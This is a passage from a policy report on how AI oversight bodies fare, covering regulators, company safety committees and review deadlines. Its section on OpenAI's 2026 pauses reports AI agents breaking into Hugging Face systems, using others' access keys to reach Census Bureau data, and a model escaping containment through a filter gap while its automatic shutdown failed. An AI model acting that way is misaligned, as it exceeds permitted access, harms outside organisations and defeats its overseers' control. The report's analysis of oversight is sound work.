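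Business groups and politicians from the governing party complained about the pace of the regulator's reviews. The regulator took 12 years to approve one utility's 2013 application to restart its Tomari 3 reactor in Hokkaido. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time under the new rules, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath a reactor at the Tsuruga plant.

The regulator caused only part of the delay. It approved the design of two reactors at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2017, but later barred the owner from operating them because of security failures at the site. After the regulator lifted the ban in 2023, the governor of the surrounding prefecture took almost two more years to agree to a restart. Courts have also stopped reactors that the regulator had cleared.

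The Japanese government narrowed the nuclear regulator's role in one way. A 2023 law moved the limit on how long reactors may operate, generally 60 years, from the regulator's statute to one administered by the economy ministry. It also let owners exclude some of the time reactors had spent offline from that limit. The regulator still has to check that ageing reactors are safe. One of its five commissioners voted against the plan, saying it did not rest on new scientific evidence or improve safety.

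Japan's nuclear regulator lost one part of its legal role after more than a decade of slow approvals, but it kept its power to refuse. Memories of Fukushima probably protect it. A new AI regulator would not have that protection if Congress created it before a serious accident.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has often tried to protect regulators by barring the president from firing their leaders without good cause. The Supreme Court rejected that protection 6–3 on 29 June 2026. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and enforces competition law. The law allowed the president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but Trump fired Slaughter in March 2025 because keeping a Democratic commissioner was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities.

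The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reasons as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone.
2. Officials who use that power do so on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to remove them at will.
3. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court.
4. Congress therefore cannot protect its commissioners from removal.

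The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Court allowed the same protection for the same agency. The dissenting justices objected that the majority had upset more than a century of law and practice, and asked why central bankers should be treated differently. The same day, in a separate case, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow.

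*Slaughter* does not directly settle the status of other agencies. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The NRC writes rules and issues licences, so another commissioner in Hanson's position would have little chance of winning in court.

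A president could likewise fire the leaders of almost any federal body that could block an AI release. The fixed terms in Rasser's plan would limit how long each leader served, but would not stop a president from firing all of them on the first day. Making the regulator go to court for each block, as Anthropic suggests, would not change this, because the Court treats the decision to sue as executive power too.

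A body that only investigates and reports might be able to keep its members' protection from being fired by the president. The Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can simply help Congress write laws, but it did not decide what protection a body with only those powers may have. If later courts allow that protection, Congress would have to choose between a federal reviewer that can block releases and one whose members the president cannot easily fire. That would be a constitutional reason to choose an adviser, separate from any argument about retaliation.

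The Congressional Research Service lists some safeguards that Congress can still use: Senate approval of appointees, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote that needs support from both parties. These can also paralyse a regulator, so their effect depends on what happens when it cannot decide. If Congress required four votes out of five to block a model, a president could make blocking impossible by leaving two seats empty. If the law instead required four votes to approve a model, the same vacancies would stop every release.

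States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the federal executive. If its constitution allowed it, California could create an AI commission whose members the governor could fire only for cause. A private regulator like Thomas's might also avoid the problem, subject to the constitutional limits Frazier describes.

### What the survival studies count

Either side can easily find individual cases that support it, but political scientists have also counted which public bodies survive. Herbert Kaufman published the first well-known count in 1976. David Lewis followed with a larger American study in 2002 and another with Daniel Carpenter in 2004. Oliver James and colleagues published a study of British bodies in 2016, as did Stephen Greasley and Chris Hanretty.

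| Study | Sample | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 organisations within US government departments in 1923 | Checked which still existed in 1973 | 148 survived (85%) and 27 did not |
| Lewis | US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 | Survival analysis, which estimates how the yearly risk of closure varies | 62% had closed; changes in political control raised the risk |
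| Carpenter and Lewis | US federal agencies created since 1946 | A model of politicians learning from rare failures, tested against closures | The risk rose at first and then fell as agencies aged |
| James and colleagues | UK executive agencies, 1989 to 2012 | Survival analysis | Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created; missed targets made no clear difference |
| Greasley and Hanretty | Hundreds of UK public bodies, 1985 to 2008 | Survival analysis | Bodies meant to make government promises credible, such as regulators, lasted longer |

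None of these studies measures the power to refuse permission, so none can show whether it makes closure more likely. Greasley and Hanretty come closest, and their result suggests that regulators as a group were not especially vulnerable to closure. But regulators also set prices, inspect premises and issue guidance, so a result for the whole group can't isolate the effect of the power to refuse permission.

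Kaufman's study excluded independent regulatory commissions, the type of body most relevant here. It also compared only two dates, so it missed any agency that opened and closed between them, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950. This is one reason Kaufman's agencies look so much safer than Lewis's, most of which did not last. Another is that Kaufman's agencies were established parts of the government, while Lewis followed new ones from the start.

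Carpenter and Lewis explain why new agencies can be at greater risk of being closed. Politicians do not know at first whether an agency is worth its cost, and they learn mainly from its occasional failures. They rarely close it right away because they have little evidence. The risk rises as failures come to light, then falls for agencies that have gone a long time with few. By this account, an AI regulator would be in most danger in its early years, when its tests would also be least reliable.

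James and colleagues studied executive agencies, which carry out work for a government department. Some, such as the medicines regulator, can refuse permission, but many others run services such as issuing passports. The study found that press attention made ministers more likely to close a predecessor's agency. An AI body would attract a lot of attention whether it could block releases or only criticise them.

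In another study from 2004, Lewis found that American agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer. Protection from removal was one kind of insulation, and *Slaughter* has taken it away from most regulators. Past survival rates may therefore make a new federal commission look safer than it would be.

Closure is also a poor measure of retaliation. A study of closures would count the Atomic Energy Commission and Japan's old regulator as failures, though both countries ended up with stronger regulation. It would count today's NRC as a survivor, despite the loss of a commissioner, the staff cuts and the White House's control over new rules.

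### An adviser that closed and a regulator that survived

The Office of Technology Assessment closed in September 1995 after Congress stopped its funding, although it had no power to block anything. Congress had created it in 1972 to explain scientific and technical questions to members of both houses, and a board with equal numbers from each party oversaw it. The office published about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

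Republicans had taken control of both houses that January for the first time in 40 years and had promised to cut the cost of Congress itself. Critics said the office's reports often arrived too late to be useful and duplicated work that others could do. Some conservatives also remembered its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme. The office cost only about $22 million a year, so closing it saved little, but it let the new majority say it had eliminated a whole agency.

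Congress cut the budget of its auditor, GAO, in the same period but kept it open. Like the technology office, GAO was an adviser, but it was much larger, and members of both parties relied on its audits of federal spending. Some scientists admired the technology office, but few voters or companies depended on it. Ontario's child advocate, also an adviser, was in a similar position when a new government closed it.

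Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, has a much stronger power and has survived two attempts to replace it. Parliament created it in 1990, after years of debate about IVF and embryo research. It is a crime to create embryos outside the body, or to use them in research, without a licence from the authority. The authority can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or take it away.

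In the mid-2000s the government planned to merge the authority with the regulator of human tissue. Ministers dropped the idea in 2007 after a parliamentary committee opposed it. In 2010 a new government, which had promised to close many public bodies, proposed to abolish the authority and give most of its work to the general healthcare regulator. Most respondents to the official consultation objected, and many feared that the authority's expertise would be lost in a larger organisation. The government abandoned the plan in January 2013 and ordered a review of how the authority could work more efficiently.

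The power to refuse may have helped the authority survive. Scientists could tell a worried public that an independent regulator had approved each embryo research project, which made the research easier to defend. If Parliament had abolished the authority without replacing its licences, researchers might have faced a ban or a new political fight. AI developers could value a regulator for a similar reason if its approval reassured customers or helped protect the developers in court.

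But the plan to abolish the authority was part of a much wider effort to cut the number of public bodies, and ministers intended another regulator to take over the licensing, so it does not look like retaliation either.

### What else could explain the cuts

Changes in political control explain several of these cases. The technology office closed after control of Congress switched parties, and both the plan to abolish the fertility regulator and Executive Order 14300 followed a change of government. Lewis's results and those of James and colleagues fit the same pattern. But partisanship does not explain why almost all of Congress voted for the ADVANCE Act.

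Visible failure explains what happened to Japan's old regulator and, to some extent, the Atomic Energy Commission. It is a weaker explanation for the technology office, whose critics could cite late reports but no disaster. Visible failures create pressure to strengthen regulation, so a regulator that wanted only to survive would have a reason to block the most dangerous products.

Allies also help a body survive. The technology office had too few, while scientists and patients helped to protect the fertility regulator. A body can lose allies by using its powers against everyone in turn. Congress let the law on independent counsels lapse in 1999, after they had investigated both parties.

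The main reason to expect retaliation is that the costs of a refusal are concentrated. Blocking a product can cost a few companies a fortune, which gives them a strong reason to lobby, while each member of the public gains only a small reduction in risk. The best example is the FTC's 1978 proposal to restrict television advertising to young children, which broadcasters, toy companies and food manufacturers campaigned against. Congress briefly let the agency's funding lapse in 1980, then passed a law that stopped it from basing the rule on the grounds it had planned to use. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency throughout, so a change of party cannot explain the retaliation.

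The FTC, however, was trying to write a rule for a whole industry, not refusing permission for a single product. A rule unites every company it affects against it, while a refusal may divide them because a developer could win customers from a rival that cannot launch. But an adviser can also impose costs that fall mostly on one company. A published warning that a model helps people build weapons could cost its developer billions of dollars, even without an order to withdraw the model.

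To find out how much the power to block affects whether a body is cut back or abolished, researchers would need to compare bodies that have it with bodies that can only advise, in the same field and period. They would have to record each body's age, size, budget and political support, and whether it had recently embarrassed anyone. The outcomes to track would include budget cuts, dismissed members, lost powers and long vacancies as well as closure. They would also need to separate reforms that weakened a body from those that replaced it with a stronger one.

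Comparing how often advisers and regulators that can refuse are closed would take a large sample, and a handful of nuclear regulators is too few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advisers have a 2% chance of closing in any year and regulators that can refuse have a 3% chance. After 20 years, about 33% of the advisers and 46% of the regulators would have closed. With 100 bodies in each group, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 14 even if the real risks were equal.

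Bodies that gained or lost a power to refuse while their other duties stayed the same would provide better evidence. Researchers could check whether attacks on them increased after the change, and whether similar bodies whose powers had not changed saw the same increase. They could also check when each regulator's budget was cut or its officials were dismissed. If retaliation is common, the cuts and dismissals should follow soon after costly refusals, and the companies refused should be among those asking for the cuts and dismissals.

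## Can a company's own safety committee stop the company?

A company's directors can usually close its safety committee whenever they choose, whereas most regulators are created by law and usually can't be abolished without a legislature's help. An internal committee does have one advantage over a regulator, which is that it can see a model months before launch and raise concerns while engineers still have time to act on them. But this helps little if managers can ignore the committee when a delay would be expensive.

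### Binding decisions and secure members

Much of the debate about these bodies starts with *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), which sets out the choices a company faces when it creates one. The most important are whether the board's decisions bind the company and who can remove its members.

An internal board is made up of employees, who know how the company works and can get information easily. But managers can disband the board, nobody can enforce its decisions in court, and members may damage their careers by opposing a launch. An external board is a separate legal entity, and its contract with the company can make the board's decisions binding. The company's directors could keep a right to override the board by the same majority. If eight of the board's ten members voted to stop a release, 80% of the directors would have to vote to go ahead.

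Even a binding decision cannot physically stop a launch. Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores its board is liability for breaking the contract. Suppose the contract sets a penalty of $50 million and a month's delay would cost $500 million. A company that cared only about money would pay the penalty and launch.

Members also need protection from dismissal. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. They also prefer boards that choose their own new members, because a company that fills every vacancy can change a board's direction without dismissing anyone. A board that needs a very large majority to act, or that cannot call an emergency meeting, will tend to let the company's plans go ahead.

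A board without legal power can still publish its objections, and its members can resign. Employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can pressure the directors. In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only board Schuett and colleagues examined that could make binding decisions. The researchers expected many companies to oppose creating another board with that power.

### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

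In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics that planned to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Employees petitioned Google to remove members they objected to, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest. Google shut the council down about a week after announcing it, before it had advised on anything. Its failure is therefore evidence about how to choose members, but it doesn't show whether Google would have followed unwelcome advice.

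Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, tried an ethics board for longer. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board advised against a small police trial of Taser-equipped drones. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans to develop such drones for schools. It had not consulted the board first, and nine of the 11 members resigned.

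Axon paused the project within days of announcing it, probably because of public criticism and the revolt on the board. The board's vote had not stopped it. But members can resign in protest only once, and Axon replaced the board with a council that advises on a limited number of products. Axon's agreement on facial recognition was not permanent either, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces.

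### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board of directors had far more power than an ethics board. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no right to appoint or remove its members. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman came back, and of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

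The board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled it. It lost because it could not run OpenAI without the staff, who threatened to leave. Schuett and colleagues had listed such threats as a way to make a company obey its ethics board, but here employees used them against the overseers.

A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the episode did not directly test a safety decision. The directors also explained themselves poorly, which gave employees little reason to take their side. A board that published strong evidence of a dangerous model might keep more support, but employees and investors would have the same financial reasons to resist a long delay.

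### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Company directors led it and Altman was one of its first members, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. That September, Altman left the committee and OpenAI gave it authority to delay a launch over safety concerns, according to Peters's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Its members all sat on OpenAI's board, so the committee was independent of the managers but still part of the company.

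The committee gained outside legal support in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they protect the assets of charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit parent. They agreed on several conditions:

- The committee would stay under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.
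- It could require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed the model to launch.
- Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would sit on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he could observe the company's board meetings.
- On safety questions, the company's directors would have to consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

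These conditions make the committee harder to abolish than Google's council was. If OpenAI took away the committee's power to halt releases, it would have to answer to two state attorneys general. But almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the conditions took effect, so the people responsible for the committee also had duties to the business.

In ordinary cases, managers make the decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and the safety committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its duties under Californian and European law, does not change this. It requires staff to present important changes to the framework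 to the committee "for oversight", but does not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

A committee in this position depends on the people it oversees to tell it when something is wrong. It could step in if managers refused the advisory group's recommendation to delay, but if the group never raised the problem, the committee might not know it had a decision to make.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how the committee uses its power. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an essay by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, notes that the committee's decisions are not public. As a sign of the committee's limited effect, the essay cites OpenAI's decision to add mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution from former employees and others. But the committee may have considered the features and found them acceptable,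 or asked for changes that nobody outside OpenAI heard about.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in 2026, at considerable cost. In July, its AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

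On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research from the new security work. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

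OpenAI paused development over safety for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). Its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing when a model reached the Critical level. This suggests that a rule written before anyone knows which product it will delay can have some effect on what a company does. But the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI another strong reason to stop, and the company was already rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

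The August improvements were not enough, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the sequence:

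1. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes.
2. A person acknowledged it three minutes later.
3. The automatic shutdown failed.
4. The model kept running for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It decided never to resume training the model involved and to start a new run instead.

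On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to WGAU's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

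In its August statement, OpenAI described the pause as its own decision and did not mention the Safety and Security Committee. In September, it credited its researchers with raising the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. It is therefore unclear whether the committee ordered any of these delays, advised on them or only heard about them.

The pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop expensive work when its managers agree there is a problem, but weak evidence about what would happen if they disagreed. OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure by September. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and the company had just disclosed that its agents had used other people's access keys to reach Census Bureau data. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI announced the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra.

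### The rules that followed

On the day it postponed the model, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets the eventual goal of a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, like those that aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because AI systems show new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability, which makes such arguments hard to construct.

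OpenAI published fuller rules, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The September escape was over in less than three hours, too fast for a committee of directors to handle. Someone on duty needed authority to stop the run without asking first. OpenAI had partly done this in August, when it told its safety, security and research teams to pause any activity that set off the most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A committee can set such rules in advance, check whether staff follow them, and keep slower decisions, such as whether to release a model, for itself.

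OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring on its premises. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce had shown that it was willing to embarrass OpenAI when it reported in September that agents apparently linked to the company had tried to break into an Education Department website. If the assessors can report directly to the Safety and Security Committee, its members will no longer have to rely only on what managers tell them.

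### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives outsiders power over its board of directors rather than over individual releases. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, can appoint some of its directors, and their appointees now hold a majority of seats.

The trustees' power to appoint directors is strong, because directors can replace the chief executive, but it is indirect. If the trustees learned two days before a launch that a model was dangerous, they could warn the directors they had appointed but could not order a delay. The directors might also disagree, since they owe duties to the company and do not take orders from the trustees who appointed them.

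*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) calls the Trust "genuinely innovative" but criticises its secrecy. The agreement that governs it is not public, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders have poorly understood powers to override it. Yoshino and Lemos sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they have some interest in recommending its design, but their complaints are specific, and Anthropic could answer them by publishing the agreement.

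Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees choose their own successors, which makes their short terms less dangerous than if the company decided who stayed. The shareholders' power is more worrying, because Anthropic said a large enough majority of them could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Outsiders do not know how large that majority must be, so they cannot tell how hard the Trust is to override. A threshold of 90% of the shares would protect the trustees much better than one of 67%.

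In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safety measures in place. It largely dropped this commitment in February 2026. Just Security quotes the company's chief scientist as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic's board to consult the Trust before changing it, but gave the Trust no veto. The trustees may have agreed with the change, but the company didn't need their approval to relax its main limit on itself. By contrast, a similar rule at OpenAI contributed to a pause six months later.

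### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has the longest public record of binding decisions. Meta announced it in 2019 to review disputes over what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must comply with the board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up or comes down. It must also reply publicly to the board's policy recommendations, but may refuse them.

Yoshino and Lemos report that the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, so a recommendation can count as adopted even if Meta left out the most burdensome part.

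A 2023 case in Cambodia shows the difference between the board's power to order and its power to recommend. Hun Sen, then prime minister, had threatened his political opponents with violence in a Facebook video. The board ordered Meta to take down the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts. Removing one video was much easier, because suspending a head of government could have put Meta's whole business in Cambodia at risk.

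Meta can also change the rules without asking the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. The board could still apply the new rules to individual posts but had no power to restore the old ones.

The board's structure makes it harder for Meta to retaliate. Meta pays into an independent trust, which funds a separate company that employs the board's staff and contracts with its members. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. It had 21 members in 2026, according to Just Security. Members can serve up to three three-year terms.

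The board's funding is less secure, because Meta is still the trust's only contributor. The board cut some of its staff in 2024. The Just Security essay argues that this dependence has not compromised the board's independence, but a founding member is not a neutral judge of that. Meta could weaken the board without breaking its contract, by letting the existing money run out.

### Why some committees last longer

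The bodies differ in what they can do, who chooses their members and whether anyone outside the company can defend them:

| Body | Strongest power | Who chooses its members | Outside legal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI council | Advice | Google | None |
| Axon's ethics board | Advice | Axon chose the first members | None |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Dismissing the chief executive | The board itself | Nonprofit law |
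| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halting a release | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Conditions set by two attorneys general |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appointing most directors | The trustees | The company's charter and trust agreement |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Reversing decisions on single posts | The board itself | Contracts and an independent trust |

OpenAI's old board controlled its own membership and had a basis in law, but it still failed to remove the person whom most employees and investors wanted in charge. Meta's Oversight Board had the further advantage that each binding decision covered only one post or a few. Meta could lose more than 100 cases without losing much money, so it had little reason to fight any of them.

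Narrow powers are harder to design for model releases, because even one decision can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The contract could still limit the committee to deciding whether the company completed the tests its policy requires and whether the results fell below the agreed threshold, rather than whether the model is safe enough. A refusal would then be harder for the company to dispute and easier for employees to understand. But the committee could not block a release over a danger the tests did not cover, and managers could rewrite the policy unless changes needed the committee's consent.

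A committee's funding and membership are easier to protect. Yoshino and Lemos recommend funding that the company cannot take back and fixed, staggered terms for members, with removal only for cause. The Just Security essay suggests an industry-wide fund, so that no single company could cut off its overseer's funding. Companies might still use their contributions to press for lenient reviewers, as FINRA's critics say has happened in finance.

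Outside legal support matters most when managers and shareholders both want to launch, because then nobody inside the company has the power and the desire to defend the committee. Of the six bodies, OpenAI's comes closest to having such support for a decision about a model, through the company's conditions with the attorneys general. But the attorneys general could help enforce a halt only if they knew the committee had ordered it.

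None of the six committees is known to have stopped an expensive product that managers still wanted to launch. OpenAI's committee may have done so in private, and managers may have dropped some plans because they expected it to object. OpenAI could make its committee's record easier to judge by publishing each order to delay a model, along with the managers' original launch date and the reason for lifting the order. It could leave out details that would help attackers.

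## Do deadlines, phased powers and expiry dates work?

The compromise proposals for AI oversight mostly use time to limit a reviewer's power. The reviewer must decide by a deadline, can hold up a release only briefly, gains stronger powers later, or closes on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. American law has used all four devices for decades, including for medicines, mergers, power grids and chemical plants.

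### Deadlines for drug approval

Between 1980 and 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug, according to the Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*. AIDS activists and drug companies complained about the wait, and Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Under the act, companies would pay fees to fund the reviews, and in return the FDA would work to deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90% of applications within 10 months, or within six months for drugs that seemed much better than existing treatments.

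GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. But for standard drugs whose active ingredients were new to the American market, the median rose from about 13 months to 20 after 1998, even though Congress had recently renewed the law with shorter deadlines. Approval times can exceed the deadline because the FDA may meet it by asking for more evidence, and the total includes the time the company takes to supply it.

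The deadlines came with a lot of money, so their own effect is hard to isolate. The fees helped the FDA increase its staff reviewing drugs and biological products from about 1,300 to 2,300. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) describes a study which estimated that every 100 extra staff cut the average review by 3.3 months. The effect of hiring was visible several years before the 1992 law. If that is right, Congress could have achieved much of the improvement by paying for more reviewers without setting deadlines, though the companies might not then have agreed to pay the fees.

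To collect the fees, the FDA also had to keep up its own spending on drug reviews, so the share of its budget left for food, medical devices and other work shrank. Until 2002, the fees could not pay for some of the monitoring of drugs already on the market. An AI oversight body with a deadline for testing new models but none for monitoring released ones would have a similar reason to neglect the monitoring.

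### Decisions made at the last minute

In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the deadlines made approvals less safe. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The last-minute drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 28. The Harvard News Office (2008) reported that last-minute drugs were also more likely to need new labels or changes in manufacturing.

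The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also pointed out that it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). That leaves few other drugs to compare them with.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used data from a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* and again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the last-minute ones had more safety problems. They suggested that officials were cutting short the final discussions about warning labels and how to manage a drug's risks. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained errors and the analysis ignored other likely causes. When they corrected for both, the link between last-minute approval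 and safety problems was no longer statistically significant.

GAO's withdrawal figures are inconclusive. For safety reasons, companies later withdrew 1.56% of the drugs the FDA approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34% of those it approved in the next four years. But the rate rose only from 3.10% for drugs approved in the eight years before the law to 3.47% for those approved in the eight years after. The FDA objected that a handful of withdrawals could produce such differences.

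A later study of drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010 counted serious new warnings as well as withdrawals, which gave it more events to analyze. Approvals made just before the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, but products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than others (HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*). Speed alone therefore doesn't explain the higher rate near deadlines. Officials may rush as a deadline approaches, or they may finish easy cases early and leave the riskier drugs for the end.

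*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) offers some evidence that officials rush approvals. It found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more harmful effects. Rushed reviews could explain this, but officials might also choose to push their most difficult files through before a break.

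The FDA has a reason to rush drug reviews even though, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes, no law requires it to meet the deadlines. The law that lets it collect fees from drug companies expires every five years, and the agency could lose that money if it has a record of missing deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues point out that anyone can see a missed deadline and budget cuts can follow quickly, while the damage from a poor decision may take years to appear and be hard to measure.

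The evidence is disputed, but the best reading is that deadlines help when the reviewer has enough staff, and push it towards approval when the evidence in a case is still unclear. A reviewer under that pressure is partly sidelined rather than stalled, because it can still refuse but has less time to find a reason to. The FDA sensibly promises to meet its deadlines in 90% of cases, which leaves some room for difficult drugs.

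### When the reviewer is late

If the FDA misses a deadline, the company still can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. Until 2016, by contrast, a company that gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the required 90 days' notice could make a new chemical if the agency had not acted by then. Congress then changed the law so that nobody may make a new chemical until the EPA has formally judged its risk.

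Between 2017 and 2022, the EPA finished fewer than 10% of its reviews of new chemicals within the first 90 days, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed complained of delays, which they blamed partly on a shortage of staff and expertise. Six said slow reviews gave an advantage to chemicals already on the market. Delay can also do harm if a new chemical is safer than the one it would replace.

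An invented example shows how the risk depends on what happens when a deadline passes. Suppose developers submit 100 AI models a year and the reviewer can properly examine 80 before the deadline. If the other 20 may launch, and 2% of models are dangerous, a dangerous one reaches the public unexamined about every two and a half years. If the 20 must wait, none launches unexamined, but the queue grows by 20 a year and reaches 60 after three years. A reviewer under pressure could hurry through all 100, which would clear the queue but hide the fact that models weren't properly examined.

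The default also affects who wants the reviewer to have enough staff. Drug companies could not sell a drug until the FDA had decided, so they agreed to pay for more reviewers. Under OpenAI's plan, a model may launch if CAISI is late, so a developer with something to hide would gain from a short-staffed CAISI. Trump's 18-month limit on reactor reviews keeps the safer default, under which a reactor must wait for approval even if the review is late.

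### Holding a merger for 30 days

US merger law puts a temporary hold on large deals. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must report large mergers to the FTC and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing them. If either agency has concerns, it can make a "second request" for information, which extends the wait until the companies have complied and generally for 30 days more. After that, the companies can merge unless the government persuades a federal judge to stop the deal.

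Most deals pass quickly. These are the figures for the year to September 2025, from the FTC and Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart (2026), in *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*:

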